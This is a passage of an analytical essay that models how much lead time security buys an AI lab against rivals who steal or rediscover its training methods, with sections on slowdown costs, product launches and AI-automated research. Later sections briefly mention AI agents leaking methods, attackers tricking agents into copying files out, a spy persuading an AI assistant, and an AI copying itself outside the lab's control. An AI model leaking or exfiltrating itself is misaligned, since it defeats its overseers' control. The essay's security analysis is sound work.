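If theft would take T months on average and rediscovery D months, the monthly rates are 1/T and 1/D. Both routes are open at the same time, so the rates add up:

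expected lead = 1 ÷ (1/T + 1/D)

Security can delay the theft of a method, but not its independent rediscovery. Suppose theft takes six months on average, while rediscovery takes a slow rival 12 months and a fast rival four. If theft and rediscovery are independent and occur at constant rates, the slow rival's monthly rates of 1/6 and 1/12 add up to 1/4, so the expected lead is four months. The fast rival's rates of 1/6 and 1/4 add up to 5/12, so the expected lead is 2.4 months.

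| Security | Lead over slow rival | Lead over fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| No extra measures | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| Halves the rate of theft | 6 months | 3 months |
| Stops theft | 12 months | 4 months |

Security cannot extend a lead beyond the time a rival needs to rediscover the lab's algorithms. Even perfect security gives the lab only four months over the fast rival, 1.6 months more than with no extra measures.

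Stopping the last half of the theft also adds more to the lead than stopping the first half. Against the slow rival, halving the theft rate adds two months, and removing the rest adds another six. The larger gain is harder for labs to get, because cheap measures mostly stop careless leaks and amateurs, and only ISL4 or ISL5 is meant to stop the remaining thieves.

These figures are averages, and individual leads would vary widely. With an average lead of four months, the rival would get half of all methods within about 2.8 months, but about one in 20 would stay secret for more than a year.

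### What slower research costs

If security slows research by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner used, a lab makes 21.6 months' worth of progress in two years. It loses 2.4 months of its lead over a rival that advances at its own steady pace.

If the lab keeps finding new methods and each one stays secret for the average time, its knowledge stays that many months ahead of the rival's. Better security lengthens this lead once, but the slowdown shortens it a little more every month.

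| Security | Rival | Months gained | Net result after two years at 90% speed | Largest slowdown worth accepting over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves theft | Slow | 2 | −0.4 | 8% |
| Stops theft | Slow | 8 | +5.6 | 33% |
| Halves theft | Fast | 0.6 | −1.8 | 2.5% |
| Stops theft | Fast | 1.6 | −0.8 | 7% |

Partial security shortens the lab's lead over both rivals, and perfect security lengthens it only over the slow one. To break even against the slow rival, the lab would have to cut the rate of theft by about 56%. No cut is large enough against the fast rival. Perfect security would probably slow research by more than 10%, given what RAND says about ISL5, but it would still lengthen the lead over the slow rival unless the slowdown reached a third.

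Aschenbrenner got a clearer answer because he compared keeping 90% of normal progress with keeping none of it, "with everything instantly stolen". In the calculation, instant theft leaves the lab with no lead without security, so stopping theft gains 12 months over the slow rival and four over the fast one, both well above the delay that security causes. If theft takes six months instead, the lab already has some lead without the extra security and gains less from it. His conclusion therefore depends on how leaky the labs are as well as on how slow the rivals are.

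The slowdown matters much less against a rival that can only copy, because the lab's methods are the rival's only source of progress. If the lab finds 10% fewer methods, the rival has 10% fewer to steal. With no rediscovery, halving the theft rate doubles the lead from six months to 12. At 90% speed, that 12-month lead is equivalent to only 10.8 months of ordinary progress, but that is still far more than six.

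Real competitors both copy and innovate. Toner told the Senate that several factors besides distillation were at least as important in helping Chinese companies follow American ones quickly, and that some were legitimate. Epoch AI thinks only a developer's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking the leaders, while copying mainly helps it catch up. If half of a rival's progress came from copying, the lab would lose roughly 1.2 months over two years from a 10% slowdown, instead of 2.4. Halving theft would then be worthwhile against the slow rival.

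### After the product launch

Launching a product that shows the method works gives rivals a third way to catch up, because they can learn from using the product. DeepSeek had a preview comparable to o1 about two months after o1's launch, and R1 after about four. Suppose rivals take three months on average to catch up after a launch, and that the lab launches six months after it first gets the method working.

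Let s be the combined monthly rate of theft and rediscovery, p the rate of the launch clock, and R the number of months before the launch. Then

expected lead = (1 − e^(−sR)) ÷ s + e^(−sR) ÷ (s + p)

The first term is the average time the secret survives before launch. The second is the chance that it is still secret at launch, multiplied by how long it stays secret afterward.

The lead over the slow rival is now 3.5 months without extra security, 4.5 if security halves theft and 6.2 if it stops theft. Perfect security adds 2.7 months instead of eight, barely more than the 2.4 months lost to the slowdown. The leads over the fast rival are 2.3, 2.8 and 3.5 months, so perfect security adds only 1.2.

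Delaying the launch adds little to the lab's lead without good security. If the lab waits 12 months instead of six, its lead over the slow rival grows by 0.4 months when theft continues and by 2.3 months when security stops theft. Without good security, a thief has usually taken the method before the later launch date.

Competition also limits how long a lab can delay releasing a model. Shlegeris notes that OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and he doubts that it could now hold back a leading model for that long.

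A rival may need another three months or so to train a new model after it learns the method. This training time extends the lead by the same amount however the rival learned the method, so it doesn't change how many months security adds to the lead.

### What the calculation leaves out

The shelf life that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe also ends when a better technique replaces a method, even if no rival has obtained it. If somebody publishes a better method after 12 months on average, the useful lead against the slow rival falls to three months without extra security and six with perfect security. The gain from perfect security then drops from eight months to three.

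A real lab also has many secrets, and one intruder with access to its research notes could take dozens in a night. The average lead per method might be the same as if thieves took them separately, but the lab could lose its whole advantage at once. Compartments limit that loss even when they don't reduce the number of successful thefts. With many secrets, a lab could also accept strict controls for a method it expects to stay unknown for a year, and let everyone in the company discuss one that competitors will probably have in a few months. The slowdown would then be smaller than 10%, but the lab would have to guess correctly which methods will stay unknown.

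The chances of rediscovery and theft probably change from month to month. Rediscovery probably becomes easier as researchers publish related work and larger experiments become affordable. Theft may be hard until an intelligence service recruits someone at the lab, after which it may get each new method almost immediately until the lab finds the spy. Catching a spy early could therefore be worth much more than the calculation implies.

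Differences in compute could also explain much of why some rivals catch up faster than others. Tadepalli's model implies that a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at 35% of the speed of one with equal compute. If the rival with equal compute rediscovers a method in four months, the smaller one would take about 11. Strict security could therefore be worthwhile against a Chinese lab that is short of chips but not against another big American lab.

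For a company with several rivals, the nearest one matters most. If three rivals work separately and each needs 12 months on average to rediscover an algorithm, the first rediscovery would come after four months on average. A government concerned only with China would count fewer of these rivals, so it could rationally want more security than the company does.

A lab won't know whether its rival is slow or fast at rediscovery. If it thinks the two are equally likely, perfect security gains it an average of 4.8 months, twice what it would lose to a 10% slowdown over two years. Halving theft gains an average of 1.3 months, which is less than the lab would lose to the slowdown. A lab in this position therefore has some reason to accept the slowdown in exchange for very good security, if it can actually achieve it.

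### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do much of the research at the leading labs, which could change how many months of lead security can add. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it has secrets worth keeping.

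Cotra (2026), who has colleagues at METR but did not work on its study, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much research labour must have sped up to produce the doubling. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if better algorithms alone doubled the pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the current labour speed-up to about ten times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12 times.

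The lead from keeping a method secret depends on whether the rival gets the same speed-up from AI. Suppose AI triples the speed at which a lab finds methods and doubles its overall rate of progress. If the slow rival gets the same help, its rediscovery time falls from 12 months to four, the same as the fast rival's. If only the leader has the help, the rival still needs 12 months, and in that time the leader makes progress that would have taken two years at the old speed. The figures in brackets show the lead in months of progress at the old speed.

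| Who has AI help | Lead with no extra security | Lead if security stops theft |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 months (4) | 12 months (12) |
| Leader only | 4 months (8) | 12 months (24) |
| Both | 2.4 months (4.8) | 4 months (8) |

Perfect security adds 16 months to the lead if only the leader has AI help and 3.2 months if both labs do, measured in months of progress at the speed before AI help. When both labs speed up, the lead gets shorter in calendar time but can still represent more progress than it used to, because theft takes as long as it did before in this example.

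### Why secrets might last longer

AI workers could let a lab share its methods with far fewer people. In the forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean expected the number of employees with access to the leading American company's most recent important secrets to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of the year. At his peak rate, each employee has a 1% chance of being compromised. A group of 2,000 would almost certainly include a spy, but the chance of having none would rise to about 13% for 200 people and 37% for 100.

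Dean thought at least one of the 200 would probably still be a spy or under pressure to leak, but he expected that person to lose access in the cut to 100. Even so, he did not expect the company to be secure against the strongest states until 2028, and then mostly because of surveillance by superhuman AI.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI workers might keep secrets better than people do. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that they far surpass humans. The lab can monitor everything an AI system writes, question it far more invasively than a person, and erase its memory when a task ends. Many of these measures would be unacceptable or far too slow for human staff. The lab could also give each employee an AI assistant that knows more than they do and tells them only what their task requires.

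Compartments slow people down because they don't know what their colleagues have learned. An AI assistant with wider access could tell a researcher that another team has already tried an experiment without describing the rest of that team's project. If this worked, it would reduce both the delays caused by security and the risk of theft. But the assistant would be a good target for a spy, who might only need to persuade it that a task requires a secret.

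Labs might also hold back their best models. The essay gives several motives, including to avoid alarming competitors or the government, and notes that a lab using AI mainly for its own research has less need to sell the newest version. But sales would be hard to replace, because companies raise money by showing investors how many people use their products. Labs might also need customers' conversations for training, and data centres are too large to hide. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. So far the delays are short. According to *Scaling Securely*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, leading companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release.

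A lab could also sell products that reveal less. Shlegeris observes that companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as research and coding tools, in which customers can't be sure what the model is doing. Rivals would learn less from studying these products than from direct access to the model, so they would take longer to catch up after a launch.

The gap in chips may matter most. AI workers, unlike people, need chips to think, so a lab with few chips would also have little AI labour. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more of the best models as researchers, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same. In Tadepalli's calculation, if AI did all the research and both labs had equally good AI, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at a tenth of the leader's speed, not 35%. That lab would need 40 months to find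 a method that an equally equipped rival could find in four. If theft still took six months on average, the leader would be about five months ahead without extra security and 40 months ahead with perfect security.

This extreme case is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's position. A rival with few chips would be unlikely to rediscover anything quickly, so theft would be its main way of keeping up.

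### Why secrets might not last

AI systems may also lead different groups to the same answers, and security researchers have already seen signs of this. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the finder and the software's developers often keep it secret, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list, reported that several independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw during the embargo. Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, was replying to someone who argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

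Lang gave no count, and one engineer's observation can't show how common the problem is. Software flaws are also easier to rediscover than training methods. Anyone can read open-source code, and a researcher can often confirm a flaw on a laptop, whereas a promising training method may need thousands of chips to test. Still, if competing labs give similar models the same research problem, they might get similar suggestions, and rivals could then arrive at the same method without stealing it.

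Competitors may also use a leader's products to do research. *Parker Whitfill's Quick Takes* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid for any of the earlier research. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically. OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself, but it would lose sales. If it released the model, a rival with enough chips would be able to rediscover OpenAI's algorithms faster without stealing anything.

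The AI workers can themselves leak a lab's methods. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab that runs thousands of agents on its own research has to keep all of them from sending its methods outside. An attacker might trick an agent into copying files to the wrong place, and a trick that works on one agent would probably work on others that run on the same model.

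Dean also considered that an AI system might copy itself to computers outside the lab's control. The copy would carry whatever the model had learned in training about the lab's methods.

Stolen weights would also become a more serious threat to methods, because a thief could use a stolen AI system that can do research to find new ones. Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion and use them to start its own, even if it had been far behind. In the two-clock calculation, one such theft would speed up the rival's rediscovery of every later method. The rival would still need chips to run the stolen researcher, which limits the damage if it has few.

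Faster research also makes each method obsolete sooner. If a lab replaces its training recipe every two months instead of every six, a thief has to keep returning for new ones. This makes a single break-in less damaging and increases the threat from a spy who stays in place or an unnoticed agent that keeps sending files out.

### If 2027 is the year that matters

How much slower research sets a lab back depends on how long the slowdown lasts, and some forecasters now think the decisive period is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

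They rely mainly on METR's study, which they think implies that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. That mismatch is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt that their forecasting method is reliable. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

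If only the next year matters, a 10% slowdown sets the lab back 1.2 months instead of 2.4. In the original calculation, without a product launch, stopping theft then lengthens the lead over both rivals. Halving theft lengthens the lead over the slow rival but still shortens it over the fast one. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 should therefore accept tighter security than someone who expects them in 2035, even if they agree about everything else.

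A lab can't get perfect security in a year. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise the protection of model weights from the third security level to the fifth, and methods are harder to protect than weights. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights too. Security measures a lab starts now would probably reduce theft in 2027 without stopping it, and by the calculation, that is worthwhile only against the slow rival.

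They also want the industry to pause or slow down, and eventually to reach an international agreement. A lab that pauses alone for six months loses six months against a rival that keeps advancing. With the leads in the two-clock calculation, it would still be ahead after the pause only if its rival was the slow one and its own security had stopped theft completely. A rival that can only copy would gain much less from the pause, because there would be nothing new to steal.
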